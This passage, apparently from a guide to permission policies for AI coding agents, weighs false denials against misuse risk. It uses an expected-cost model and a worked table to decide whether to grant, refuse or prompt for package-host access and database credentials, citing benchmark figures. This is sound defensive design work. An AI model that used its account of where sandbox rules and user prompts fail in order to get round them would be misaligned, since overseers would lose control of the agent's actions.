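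The tester should rank the rules by the number of tasks affected, not the number of refusals. Under Boundary-Bench's strict policy, network refusals made up 90.5% of all refusals, largely because agents and installers kept retrying. One run had 171 network refusals. But refusals of privileged operations occurred in 60 tasks, while network refusals occurred in 55.

A count of false denials can overstate the damage they do. With *AgentBouncer*, only 7.45% of the harmless tool calls that were falsely denied failed because of it. The count can also understate the damage, because an agent that expects a refusal may never attempt the call, so the log records no denial.

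Small tests can miss substantial losses. If the true success rates are 72.5% and 65.1%, as in Boundary-Bench, a tester needs roughly 600 independent runs at each restriction level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 5% significance. Comparing the same tasks at each restriction level reduces that number. A team with 30 test tasks will learn more from replaying solutions and reading the failed runs than from comparing success rates.

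The tests can also show that a policy is too strict to be worth refining. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's 20-task test, the fixed policy that refused every change completed none of the tasks. AgentBouncer's fixed profile reduced task success from 72.94% to 8.24%.

### When to grant a permission outright

The rule that causes the most false denials may also be the one that prevents the worst attack. Before loosening it, an administrator can compare the expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that the task needs the permission, *C* the cost of refusing it when the task does, *q* the chance that someone misuses it if the agent has it, and *H* the harm from that misuse. Granting the permission is better than refusing it if

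*pC* > *qH*.

The numbers in these examples are invented. When the agent starts on the failing test, it has a 3% chance of needing the package hosts. If it does need them, it can request them later, so refusing them now would cause only a short delay, costing $2. The expected cost of refusal is 0.03 × $2 = $0.06. If the hosts stay open throughout the run, the chance of misuse is 1 in 20,000 and the harm would be $10,000, so the expected cost is $0.50. The administrator should therefore leave the hosts out of the starting policy.

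After the agent has read the changelog, the chance that it needs the hosts is 90%, and a refusal would now cost $20 in developer time if it does. The expected cost of refusal is therefore $18. Opening the hosts for just one installation reduces the chance of misuse to 1 in 100,000 and the expected harm to $0.10, so the harness should now grant the request.

Suppose another agent requests a credential for the production database while investigating a fault. There is a 20% chance that it needs the credential, and refusing would cost $50 if it does, so the expected cost of refusing is $10. Granting the credential carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse, which would cause $500,000 in harm. The expected cost of granting it is therefore $500, so the administrator should refuse.

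The chance of misuse is the hardest number to estimate. A benchmark's attack success rate covers only runs that are attacked, so it has to be multiplied by the chance of an attack. If one run in 10,000 is attacked and 10% of attacks succeed, the chance of misuse is 1 in 100,000. The break-even point, *pC*/*H*, is often easier to calculate. For the production credential, it is $10 / $500,000, or 1 in 50,000. The administrator then only has to judge whether misuse is more likely than that.

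*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, measures risk using three factors that can help estimate the harm: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how much of the system it can affect. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $500, but a company that could not survive the larger loss should set a maximum acceptable harm and refuse anything that could exceed it, however unlikely.

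### Adding the option to ask

A prompt costs the user some attention, and the user may make either kind of mistake. Let *a* be the cost of answering, *d* the chance that the user stops a misuse, and *f* the chance that the user turns down a request the task needs. The expected cost of asking is

*a* + *fpC* + (1 − *d*)*qH*.

Suppose answering a request costs $1 and users turn down 5% of the requests that are needed. One user stops 14% of misuse, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, and a very careful one stops 90%. The last row of the table adds a read-only credential for a copy of the database that omits personal details, which reduces the possible harm to $5,000.

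| Permission | Grant | Refuse | Ask, user stops 14% | Ask, user stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package hosts for the whole run | $0.50 | **$0.06** | $1.43 | $1.05 |
| Package hosts for one installation | **$0.10** | $18.00 | $1.99 | $1.91 |
| Full production credential | $500.00 | **$10.00** | $431.50 | $51.50 |
| Read-only credential for the copy | $5.00 | $10.00 | $5.80 | **$2.00** |

The lowest-cost option in each row is in bold. For the installation, a prompt costs more than it saves even with the careful user, so a standing rule is better. For the full production credential, prompting is better than refusing only if the user stops more than 98.3% of misuse. Few organisations could count on that, so most would do better to give the agent a less powerful credential.

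For the read-only credential, asking the user is the best option if the user stops 90% of misuse, but if the user stops only 14%, asking costs more than granting the permission outright. The break-even point is 30%, since 0.30 × $5 equals the $1.50 that the prompt costs in attention and mistaken refusals.
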